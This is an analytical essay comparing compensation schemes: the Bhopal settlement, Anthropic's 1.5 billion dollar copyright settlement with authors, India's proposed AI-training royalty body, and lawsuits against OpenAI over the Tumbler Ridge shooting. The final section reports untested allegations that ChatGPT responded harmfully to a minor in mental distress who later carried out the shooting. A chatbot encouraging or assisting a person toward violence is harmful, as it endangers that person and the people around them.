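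In 1989 the court had said it would reconsider the settlement if its assumptions about deaths, permanent disabilities and catastrophic injuries proved wholly unrelated to reality. There were 77 per cent more deaths than it had assumed, and far fewer permanent disabilities and catastrophic injuries. Its estimate of minor injuries was the most inaccurate, but the promise to reconsider did not cover them.

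The judges especially criticized the government's conduct. In 1991 the court had made the government responsible for any shortfall and told it to buy insurance for future victims. The government never bought the insurance. The judges called this "gross negligence" and refused to let the government pass the cost on to Union Carbide. The government had also opposed earlier attempts by victims' groups to reopen the settlement, and in 2004 it told the court that claimants had received more than the law would reasonably have given them.

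The judges also doubted that there had been a shortfall, since the fund had paid every award, distributed a surplus and still held 500 million rupees. They ordered the government to use the remaining money for pending claims. But the surplus didn't show that the awards had covered people's losses. Because the government had to pay if the fund ran out, it had a financial reason to keep awards low.

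Survivors of Nazi persecution could ask Germany for more after 1952, but the Bhopal victims could not seek more from Union Carbide. According to Open University's *Bhopal 2023*, five survivors' organisations condemned the ruling. Rashida Bee, who leads one of them, said the judges had ignored arguments that Union Carbide obtained the settlement by fraud. A lawyer for the victims had alleged fraud in court, but the judges rejected the argument, citing the many hearings held before the settlement. They also objected to victims' groups riding "on the coattails" of the government's petition. Dow's *Government of India Curative Petition* explains that only the parties to the original judgment may bring such a petition. The victims were not parties in 1989 because the Act had put the government in their place.

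## Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2025–2026

In August 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), this is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. It is the first settlement in a major American lawsuit over AI training.

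Unlike the Bhopal victims, the owners could know roughly what a claim was worth, because the parties had listed every book by the time a judge first approved the total.

### The ruling on training and piracy

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had copied books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis in June 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. It kept more than seven million of them in a "central library", though it would not necessarily use them all for training.

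In June 2025 William Alsup, the federal judge in San Francisco hearing the case, gave a split ruling. American law permits some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use". Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because it was transformative, meaning it turned the books into something different. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) explains that he also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings, scanning the pages and destroying the originals. But he treated downloading and keeping pirated copies as a separate infringement, and he scheduled a trial for December 2025 to decide what Anthropic owed for it.

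In July he certified a class of copyright owners, but only for the piracy claims. *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, points out that the ruling on training therefore applies only to the three original plaintiffs.

Class certification expanded the case against Anthropic from the claims of three writers to those of the owners of nearly half a million books. Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to reverse the certification, complaining of "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). The company argued that courts seldom certify classes in copyright cases because the circumstances differ from one owner to the next. The two sides settled before the appeals court ruled.

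### Statutory damages in place of proved loss

Copyright owners who seek compensation for lost sales have to prove those losses, and most of these owners could have proved very little. They had lost, at most, the sale of a copy or two of each book to Anthropic. At a hypothetical price of 15 dollars, one copy of each of the 482,460 books in the settlement would have cost the company about 7 million dollars.

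American law offers owners an alternative called statutory damages. The owner proves the infringement, and the court awards an amount per work from a range fixed by law, with no need for evidence of financial loss. The range runs from 200 dollars, for someone who infringed innocently, to 150,000 dollars for someone who did so wilfully. The minimum for ordinary infringement is 750 dollars, which Alsup described as the most common award. Multiplying these amounts by the number of books gives Anthropic's exposure:

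| Amount per book (dollars) | Total for 482,460 books (dollars) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 96 million |
| 750 | 362 million |
| 3,109 (the settlement) | 1.5 billion |
| 150,000 | 72.4 billion |

Some news reports said damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Damages for the books on the final list would not have reached that much even at the highest rate, so the figure was probably based on a larger number of books.

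Anthropic could hope for an award near the bottom of the range, since awards of 750 dollars are so common. But a 2 per cent chance of paying the maximum would by itself add about 1.45 billion dollars to the expected loss, nearly as much as the settlement. A judgment of 72 billion dollars could also have ruined a young company, which is a reason to pay more than the expected loss.

The authors also had reasons to settle. The appeals court might have broken up the class or overturned Alsup's finding on piracy. Even if the authors had won, their victory might not have lasted. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, noted that several courts have seen a possible constitutional problem with statutory damages for very large classes, because the total can be so high.

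Anthropic's complaint about pressure therefore had some merit. Its potential liability came from multiplying a fixed amount by half a million and depended very little on evidence of what the owners had lost. Without a class action, though, few authors would have sued over one pirated book, and the company would have paid almost nothing for an infringement that a judge had already found.

### From 1.5 billion dollars to about 3,000 a book

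The parties agreed on the total with the help of a mediator. Dividing 1.5 billion dollars among 482,460 books gives 3,109 dollars a book before fees, slightly more than four times the common award of 750 dollars and about 2 per cent of the maximum. Alsup also compared the settlement with one over Google's scanning of books, which another court had rejected. The Google settlement offered at most a tenth as much per book and would also have released future claims.

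The award is a flat-rate payment for each book, whether it is a bestseller or a monograph that sold 200 copies.

The costs came out of the fund. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) allowed about 101.6 million dollars for the lawyers, 2.6 million for their expenses and 18.2 million for running the settlement, plus 15,000 dollars for each of the three lead plaintiffs. In Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a blog that monitors the publishing business, the novelist Courtney Milan works out what was left:

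- The deductions come to 122.5 million dollars, which leaves 1,377.5 million.
- Owners had claimed 440,490 of the books.
- Each claimed book therefore earns 3,127 dollars.

The amount per book is slightly higher after costs than before them, because costs took 8.2 per cent of the fund and the owners of 8.7 per cent of the books did not claim. If every owner had claimed, the amount would have been about 2,855 dollars per book. None of the money goes back to Anthropic. Unclaimed shares go to the other claimants, and if a final remainder is too small to be worth distributing, the court can direct it to a suitable cause.

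### What claimants had to prove

The claim form on the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed three conditions. The claimant had to own the right to reproduce the book, fully or in part. The book had to be on the works list, the parties' definitive list of titles. The claimant could not be a director, officer or employee of Anthropic, or work for a federal agency or the court. Claimants did not have to show a lost sale, or that Claude had ever used or repeated any of the book.

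The works list showed whose books Anthropic had taken, whereas the Agent Orange veterans could not prove a comparable link to individual victims. Anthropic's downloads came with data identifying the books, and the parties could match this data with commercial catalogues and copyright records.

To be on the list, a book had to meet these requirements:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of the two pirate collections.
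- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers that publishers and Amazon use.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The owner had also registered it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication.

The rules on registration come from copyright law. Owners who register too late cannot obtain statutory damages, and a registration within five years creates a presumption that the details on the certificate, such as the owner's name, are correct. Without these rules, the class would have included people who needed to prove their losses or ownership individually.

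The requirements excluded most of what Anthropic had taken. The two collections held about seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), and the list has 482,460. Many foreign books had no American registration, and several Italian publishers asked to join without success. Some American authors missed out on payment because their publishers had failed to register their books. The Authors Guild advises them to check their contracts, since a publisher that promised to register a book and did not may owe them the money they missed. One large publisher, Macmillan, has offered to compensate its authors for such losses.

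The settlement's administrator sent notices to 594,945 possible class members, and all but about 89,000 apparently reached an address. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the remaining books, while in a typical class action about 10 per cent of those entitled make a claim. An award of 3,000 dollars was large enough to justify the time needed to file a claim, and publishers could claim for thousands of titles at once.

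The claim rate is the percentage of books claimed, not of people who claimed, although an Anthropic lawyer said that more than 91 per cent of "authors and publishers" had claimed. A book counted as claimed if one owner filed a claim. If the administrator could not reach a co-owner named in the claim, that co-owner forfeited their share. The proportion of authors who will receive money may therefore be lower.

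### Dividing the award between author and publisher

The class included publishers with exclusive licences, who legally own the rights they have licensed, and authors who earn royalties from those rights, who are "beneficial" owners. For trade and university press books, the allocation plan split the money equally by default between the author's side and the publisher's, but either could ask for a different split if their contract supported it. Textbooks and professional books had no default because their contracts follow no common pattern for dividing such money. Self-published authors and those who had recovered their rights received the full payment.

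The default spared hundreds of thousands of owners from having to find old contracts, but many authors resented it. Writer Beware calculated that one publisher, Bloomsbury, would receive about $21 million for its 14,087 titles. Professor Lea Bishop (2026) argued in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* that the money belonged to authors and that the plan would divert most of it to publishers.

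The equal split has a basis in publishing contracts, which often divide the proceeds of a copyright suit equally between author and publisher. It also gives authors a larger share than they usually earn in royalties on a sale. Because the settlement did not measure harm, nobody examined whether publishers suffered half of it.

Tying payment to ownership could exclude people who wrote or translated the books. According to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*, translators who worked for a flat fee get nothing because they have no continuing right to income from the book. The same would have applied to the writers of about 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books, whose contracts gave all rights to the games publisher Wizards of the Coast. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) reports that the company is giving them its share anyway.

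When claimants disagree about a split, the administrator first asks them to settle it between themselves. If they cannot, the court-appointed special master, Theodore Cheng, decides based on the law and their contracts. His decision is final, and the papers stay confidential. Many of the disputes have arisen over out-of-print books, because a publisher may still hold rights to a book it no longer sells. Other books are listed as disputed even though the claimants agree. In *Anthropic Settlement*, Powers (2026) complained that the website still listed seven of her books as disputed although she and her publisher had both confirmed the same split.

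No court appointed the Claims Conference or reviewed its 1952 settlement, whereas the class in the Anthropic case existed only because three people had sued and a judge had certified it. The parties could list the members of the class, or at least their books, which nobody could have done for the Conference's heirless claims. The Conference distributed its money by need, but the Anthropic settlement distributes money by ownership. A prosperous publisher therefore collects on every title, while a poor author with one unregistered book collects nothing, and even the shares that nobody claims go to other owners. This rule seems reasonable for an infringement of property rights, but it would have been indefensible for the survivors of 1952.

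### The release and the right to opt out

Anthropic obtained a fairly narrow release, covering only the books on the list and only what the company did before 25 August 2025. Class members gave up claims over "inputs", meaning the pirating and copying of their books before a model produces an output. They can still sue if Claude reproduces their work, and over anything Anthropic does later. India has taken up the separate question of whether developers should pay royalties for future training.

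The release seems to cover past training as well as piracy. This was valuable to Anthropic because Alsup's ruling on training did not apply to most of the class, and other judges might have disagreed with him. The class's claim was over the downloading and storage of pirated copies, though news reports such as ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) have described the money as payment for training Claude on them. In the agreement, Anthropic states that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. It must destroy the pirated files, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence.

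Copyright owners could opt out of the settlement. By the deadline in February 2026, the administrator had received 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 books, less than 0.4% of the total. Martínez-Olguín refused most late requests but accepted two. One was from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who learned of the settlement a day after the deadline, could not understand the English notice and then had a stroke. The judge rejected a request from the entertainment lawyer Donald Passman, to whom the administrator had written three times.

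About 100 of the authors and publishers who left the settlement are now suing Anthropic in joined cases. If they won the maximum for all 1,802 books, they would share $270 million. At the common rate of $750 per book, they would get less than a quarter of what the settlement pays, and they might get nothing. According to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*, the company argues that some of their claims were filed after a three-year time limit. PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reports that both sides have agreed to try private mediation by June 2027.

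### The objections and the court's answers

Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. She had received 54 objections or comments, some of them from people outside the class.

Many objectors thought the total too low and pointed to the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 a book. She answered that they had not made "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial". The class would have received nothing if it had lost, and even a win could have led to years of appeals. That is a good answer to the claim that a trial would have paid better. It does not show that $3,000 matches what any author lost, but an award of statutory damages would not have shown that either.

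Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some authors found the payment small beside the continuing threat from AI companies. If AI-written text takes readers away from human authors, the harm comes from the models' outputs, not from the pirated files. It would also fall on writers whose books Anthropic never downloaded, so no list of titles could identify its victims, and the settlement does not try to compensate for it.

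The objectors had more success with the lawyers' fees, although the judge formally overruled them on this too. The class's lawyers first asked for 300 million dollars, a fifth of the fund, and later reduced this to 187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín considered even the lower figure a windfall. She based the fee on the value of the lawyers' time rather than on a percentage of the fund. Their time was worth 27.1 million dollars for some 34,400 hours, including work still to come. She multiplied this by 3.75 to reward the risk and the result, which gave 101.6 million, or 6.8 per cent of the fund. The lawyers still earn nearly 3,000 dollars an hour, about as much as an owner receives for a book. But the reduction from their second request added some 195 dollars to the award for each claimed book. She is also holding back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed.

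A third group wanted to add books to the list or drop the registration requirement. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. The judge held that they had no right to object, because the settlement took nothing from them and they could still sue over their own books.

This is legally correct, but it offers many of them little in practice. Those who registered too late, or never, cannot obtain statutory damages for the downloads. They would have to prove an actual loss, perhaps the price of a single copy, and a lawyer would cost far more than that. Anthropic treated registered and unregistered books the same way, yet the owner of a registered book gets about $3,000, while the owner of an unregistered one has a claim hardly worth bringing. Congress created this difference,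 not the settlement. A negotiated payment could have included both owners, but Anthropic had little reason to pay people who posed no serious threat in court.

Other objectors asked for new licensing schemes, for Claude to credit its sources, or for the deletion of Anthropic's models. Martínez-Olguín replied that these went beyond what the settlement could provide.

### Payments and appeals

Anthropic is paying in four instalments: 300 million dollars in October 2025, another 300 million after final approval, 450 million by September 2026 and the last 450 million by September 2027, or earlier if it raised enough money. The first three make up 70 per cent of the total, so the administrator planned to send claimants about 70 per cent of each award at first.

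These payments began in the week of 23 November 2026, at 2,203.56 dollars a book. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Verge that Courtney Milan had received hers, and Entangled Text reports that authors were being paid that week. If the payment is exactly 70 per cent of the full award, the full award will be about 3,150 dollars, slightly above Milan's earlier estimate, perhaps because the fund has earned interest. An author who splits the award equally with a publisher received about 1,100 dollars. Owners of disputed books have to wait for their payments.

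The last instalment should follow soon. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, which obliged it to pay within 30 days, by about 19 December. Without the listing, claimants might have waited until the autumn of 2027. They would also have carried the risk that the company ran into financial trouble before then, much as the Claims Conference depended on Israel to forward its share.

Law firms that the judge had left out of the fee award filed two appeals in August. Mealey's' *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the appeals challenge only the fees. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers’ Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026) interprets the agreement to mean that such an appeal does not delay payments to the class. The appeals court has probably not decided either appeal yet, since it seldom rules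 within a few months.

The third appeal was potentially more serious, because an appeal against the settlement itself could have stopped all payments until it was decided. A class member whose objection had failed gave notice of the appeal on 31 August, twelve days after the deadline, challenging the size of the awards, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that in September the class's lawyers and Anthropic agreed to treat the settlement as in force, on the assumption that no late appeal would go ahead. The payments in November suggest that none has gone ahead.

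## India's proposed royalty body for AI training

Under a plan that India's industry department published in December 2025, the law would permit AI developers to train on copyrighted works in return for royalties. Developers would be paying for a permitted use, not compensating creators for a proved wrong. Anthropic, by contrast, paid for copying it had already done. In form, though, the plan is probably the closest proposal yet to a representative body funded by AI developers. One organisation would collect money from all developers and distribute it to creators, who would not have to prove any loss.

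In April 2025, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up the committee that proposed the plan. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) reports that most of the technology companies consulted wanted a copyright exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), which would let them train AI without paying. The creative industries unanimously wanted voluntary licensing, in which each copyright owner can negotiate or refuse. A majority of the committee rejected both proposals. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) called the committee's plan probably the most comprehensive government attempt to arrange payment for AI training.

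### How the scheme would work

The plan would give every AI developer a licence to train on any copyrighted work it had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners could not refuse. *AI Training and Copyright in India*, a guide by the law firm Intepat, notes that the licence would not entitle developers to get around a paywall or login. A newspaper could therefore presumably still charge for access to its archive.

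In return, developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their AI systems, and would owe nothing until a product began to earn money. A government-appointed committee would set the rate and review it every three years, and its decisions could be challenged in court. LatestLY, an Indian news site, reports that the committee would include legal, economic and technical experts, along with representatives of the AI industry and the collecting body. It also reports that the working paper leans towards a flat percentage of worldwide revenue as the most practical basis.

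The money would go to a new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), which rightsholders would create and the government would designate. Its members would be copyright societies and similar organisations, one for each class of work, such as music. CRCAT would divide the royalties among these organisations, which would pay individual creators. Creators would have to register their works with a society, but they would not have to be members of one.

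The licence would also apply retroactively, so companies that have already trained commercial models would pay for that use. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, at an Indian law school, objects in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that the requirement of lawful access would apply only to future training. A developer that had trained on pirated books could then avoid liability by paying the royalty. The committee thought that courts could deal with past piracy, but the Centre doubts that they could once Parliament had licensed the training retroactively. If the Centre is right, Parliament would in effect release the owners' claims against developers, much as the Indian government released the claims of the Bhopal victims.

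### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer earns 2 billion dollars a year worldwide from a chatbot, and the rate is 1 per cent. It owes CRCAT 20 million dollars. By some agreed measure, 70 per cent of the copyrighted material it trained on was text, 20 per cent was images and 10 per cent was music. If each society then pays the same amount for every registered work, and running costs are zero, the division looks like this:

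| Class of work | Society's share (dollars) | Registered works | Payment per work (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 14 million | 2 million | 7.00 |
| Images | 4 million | 8 million | 0.50 |
| Music | 2 million | 100,000 | 20.00 |

In this example, a song earns 40 times as much as a photograph, mainly because so few songs are registered. If owners registered 10 million texts instead of 2 million, the payment for each would fall from $7 to $1.40, and the developer would still owe $20 million. As in the Bhopal settlement, extra claimants reduce everyone's share, but here the total can grow because the royalty is proportional to the chatbot's revenue.

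Revenue is easy to audit, and a levy on it spares start-ups with no sales yet. But revenue is a poor measure of how much a developer has copied. Two companies could train on the same books, and the one with more customers would pay more. The Cyril Shroff Centre also objects that revenue has no rational connection with the harm to rightsholders, and that a company can have revenue without profit. The first objection would be serious if the levy were meant as compensation, but it matters less if the levy is a price, since many licences charge a share of sales.

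The Centre's objection to using worldwide revenue is harder to answer. If 50 countries each copied India and charged 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, developers would owe half their revenue. Charging a percentage of Indian revenue instead would avoid this but raise far less.

### Dividing the money without tracing contributions

Nobody can say how much a particular novel contributed to a chatbot. During training, a model slightly adjusts a huge number of internal values, called weights, in response to each passage, and no weight corresponds to any one book. The working paper cites three American copyright scholars, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, who argued that this makes it very difficult to pay owners in proportion to what their works contributed.

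One could in theory train the model again without the novel and compare the results. But removing one book from millions would hardly change the model, so almost every work would seem worthless by itself, even though the model could not exist without them collectively. The same problem affects bargaining. Sy Damle, a former US Copyright Office official whom the paper also cites, told Congress in 2023 that no individual owner could demand more than a nominal payment, because developers have so much other material available.

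The committee used these points against voluntary licensing, and they do support paying creators as a group. CRCAT would need to know only roughly how heavily a developer had used each class of work, and developers would have to file a summary of their training data, including its types and sources. But even a rough estimate depends on the unit the rate-setters choose, and that choice could matter more to a photographer than the rate itself. Films would probably receive most of the money if CRCAT measured use by file size, but photographs might if it counted works.

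Each society would then make its own allocation plan. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects equal shares to be too small to encourage anyone to create, and thinks that valuing each work would be subjective and probably unfair. As a compromise, a society could set standard rates by type of work, such as one for novels and another for news articles. The German forced labour foundation similarly gave each type of property loss a standard value. Such rates would not show what any work had contributed, but they would be inexpensive to administer, and creators could see how their payments were set.

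The people AI harms are also not always the people the scheme would pay. The working paper cites research in *Harvard Business Review* that found a 30 per cent fall in writing jobs after ChatGPT's launch and a 17 per cent fall in image creation jobs after AI image generators appeared. Royalties would go to the owners of existing works, so an illustrator who lost her commissions but had sold the rights to her pictures might get nothing, while the company that bought the rights was paid every year.

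### Objections to the plan

Many critics object that owners could not opt out of having their works used for training. The committee replied that opt-outs mainly help large companies. Small creators often don't know they can opt out, and cannot check whether developers have respected their choice. Once someone has copied a work and stripped out the data identifying its owner, the opt-out no longer protects it. The committee also feared that widespread opt-outs would leave models with narrower and more biased data.

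These are good reasons to think that an opt-out protects creators only weakly, but they don't justify giving creators no protection. The paper quotes a European Parliament study that criticised opt-outs for treating silence as consent. The Indian plan would go further and override an express refusal. The Cyril Shroff Centre suggests adding an opt-out to the licence. Developers would probably lose less data this way than they do under the European Union's opt-out, because owners who stayed in would earn royalties. This seems a reasonable compromise, although it would not solve the problem of checking.

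The committee's argument about small creators also counts against its own plan. A poet who has never heard of the right to opt out is unlikely to have heard of CRCAT either. Developers could use her poems automatically, but she would be paid only if she registered them. Letting non-members register helps those who know about the scheme, but money owed to the rest would go to other people or sit unpaid. The societies would also have to verify authorship and remove duplicate claims for an enormous number of works, which the Cyril Shroff Centre considers close to impossible. Bhopal's claims office took more than a decade to check far fewer claims.

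Others object to the way the price would be set. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the paper, predicts lawsuits over the difference between the official valuation and what owners could have earned in a free market. Judges would struggle to decide such cases, because a compulsory licence would remove most of the market they could have used to work out the price. Developers would have little reason to pay separately for permission to train on something they could already read lawfully. Most creators could be paid for training only through CRCAT and its members, so those who thought the rate too low could not sell elsewhere.

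OpenAI's agreements with News Corp, Condé Nast, Le Monde and others provide some evidence of prices, but these are large publishers and their deals cover different things. The committee argues against relying on such deals because the internet may contain the work of a billion owners, and no developer could negotiate with them all. Established companies have also collected much of their data already, so the cost of negotiating would fall mostly on newcomers.

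The economist Christian Peukert reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 study for the European Parliament, which recommended a compulsory licence with a rate set by a regulator, as PYMNTS reported. Peukert wanted to maintain the supply of new work, because there is evidence that creators produce less after learning that developers have trained AI on their work. The study also found that users, not AI companies, largely bear the cost of copyright royalties. A levy of this kind would therefore do little to punish developers, which is acceptable if the levy is meant as a price for using the work but would be a weakness if it were meant as a penalty.

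India's technology industry association, Nasscom, had representatives on the committee and dissented. It wanted developers to be free to mine any material they could lawfully access, including for commercial purposes. Under its proposal, owners of openly available works could opt out with a machine-readable notice, and owners of other works could restrict mining by contract. Nasscom called compulsory royalties a "tax on innovation", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The majority answered that a free exception would leave creators powerless to seek payment, and that even with an opt-out it would favour large rightsholders over small ones. Storyboard18's *India proposes landmark AI law* reports that the information technology ministry supported the majority.

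Bharath Reddy, a think tank researcher, also prefers an opt-out for public material, combined with commercial licences for private datasets. Reddy (2026) argues in *Takshashila Policy Advisory* that the committee's plan would slow innovation and fail the creators it is meant to protect.

### The Delhi High Court's ruling in ANI v. OpenAI

The committee chose not to wait for a lawsuit already before the Delhi High Court. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles to train and run ChatGPT, and had asked the court to stop this until the case was decided. Justice Amit Bansal refused that request on 24 July 2026. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright.

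Bansal held provisionally that OpenAI's training fell under "fair dealing", the exceptions in Indian copyright law for purposes including private or personal use and research. He also thought an order against OpenAI would harm ChatGPT's millions of Indian users and the development of Indian models. Thyagarajan explains in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the working paper had left open whether fair dealing already covered training, and had proposed that developers pay for it. In Bansal's view, OpenAI did not need ANI's permission for the training and owed it nothing.

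Bansal reasoned that it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from multiple sources. That is a strong argument against voluntary licensing, but not against CRCAT, because the committee designed its single licence to avoid this problem. The ruling also does not prevent Parliament from adopting the plan. Before the decision, the Cyril Shroff Centre noted that a new law could require payment even from developers with a good fair dealing defence. But the plan would be politically harder to adopt, because the committee could present the levy as a payment for legal certainty, and developers have less reason to pay for that if a court has already told them they can train without paying.

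Both sides have challenged the decision. ANI argues that fair dealing is narrower than the American doctrine of fair use and does not allow commercial exploitation on this scale, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). OpenAI objects to Bansal's finding that Indian copyright law applied because OpenAI accessed the articles from India. In a filing on 21 November, it argued that access alone is not infringement and that Indian law does not cover training on servers abroad, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover* (2026). The court listed both challenges for 5 December 2026.

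If OpenAI is right that Indian copyright law does not cover training abroad, foreign developers don't need an Indian licence for it, and CRCAT's levy would fall mainly on companies that train in India. The Cyril Shroff Centre warned that developers would then move their training elsewhere while still selling to Indian customers. Parliament could instead charge any company that sells AI products in India, wherever it trained them. That charge would be harder to avoid, but it would look less like a copyright royalty and more like the tax Nasscom complained of.

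The plan has stalled. The public consultation closed on 6 February 2026, after an extension. In December 2025, an official promised a second paper, on copyright in AI-generated content, within about two months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*. On 4 October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* reported that the committee had still not prepared it.

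## Funds proposed for injury and catastrophe caused by AI

Levies such as India's would pay for the use of property. Deaths and injuries are harder to compensate, because claimants have to link the harm to something a model or its developer did. Courts in California are now dealing with that problem in cases arising from a school shooting in Canada.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

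### The claims against OpenAI

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. One of the lawsuits says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

In April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooting. On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

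The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the shooter a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company overruled them. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the September complaints blame the company's public relations side, led by Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision, and denied that political or public relations factors had influenced it. No court has tested the allegations.

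The dead and wounded are known, and the school can identify who was in the building, so these harms are not diffuse in the way that the harm from Agent Orange was. The dispute is over whether OpenAI did something wrong and whether that caused the harm, which are the first two things a claimant normally proves. British Columbia says in its own lawsuit that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". Whether it would have depends on how officers would have assessed a report in June 2025, and on whether their response would still have had an effect the following February.

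The plaintiffs may have a more direct argument based on what ChatGPT told the shooter. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes Corley as saying that a "central issue" is how the chatbot responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. If the logs show that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, the plaintiffs will not have to rely entirely on guesses about the police.

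### The failed mediation and the choice of court

OpenAI first dealt with the province and the town directly. In March, Altman and Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, held a conference call with British Columbia's premier, David Eby, and the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, Darryl Krakowka. Eby said afterwards that Altman had agreed to apologise and to help develop recommendations for mandatory reporting of dangerous uses of AI, according to CTV News. In April, Altman wrote in a letter that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to Global News' *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police* (2026).

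On 3 September Eby blamed OpenAI for the 30 new lawsuits, saying that it had walked away from mediation. He called this inexcusable and disgraceful. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) does not name the participants in the mediation or mention any offer, so we cannot judge whether OpenAI rejected a reasonable sum or an extravagant one. The company did not immediately respond to Eby. Kwon had written that week that it would "continue to engage in good faith". But Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said in a statement by the B.C. government (2026) that OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm.

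The claims could be worth vastly different amounts in different courts, which makes it harder to agree on a sum. Jay Edelson, the families' American lawyer, told CP24 (2026) in April that they would probably seek more than a billion US dollars. The families' Canadian law firm says that British Columbia caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars, and that no Canadian court has awarded more than 1.5 million in punitive damages. The firm also says, in a statement in Unpublished's *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, that the estates of the murdered children could not claim against OpenAI there and that their relatives could seldom recover anything.

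If all 37 claimants received the capped amount, the total would be about 17 million Canadian dollars. Compensation for lost earnings and medical care would add to that, and could be very large for a child such as Maya Gebala, who was catastrophically injured in the shooting at age 12. Even so, the difference between the possible awards in the two courts is enormous.

In mid-September OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports OpenAI's argument that the witnesses and records are in the province and that the case involves Canadian policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools. Such arguments are ordinary in a case like this, and Union Carbide used similar ones to move the Bhopal litigation to India. But they also give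 OpenAI a reason to wait, because a company that expects to move a claim to a court with low caps on damages will not want to settle for what a Californian court might award.

### The province's claim for its own costs

Eby said on 3 September that British Columbia intended to join the families' litigation. The province instead filed a separate lawsuit in San Francisco on 21 September, which Sharma described as "running parallel" to the families' case. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that if the province wins, the money will support the community and help build a new school to replace the one where the shooting happened.

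In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (2026), British Columbia lawyer Kyla Lee explains that the province wants to recover its own costs, as it has tried to do from opioid manufacturers, rather than damages for anyone's grief. It is therefore not acting as a representative body for the victims. The province's costs are substantial. According to a headline on the news site CKOM, federal and provincial spending on a new school and health centre comes to 200 million dollars.

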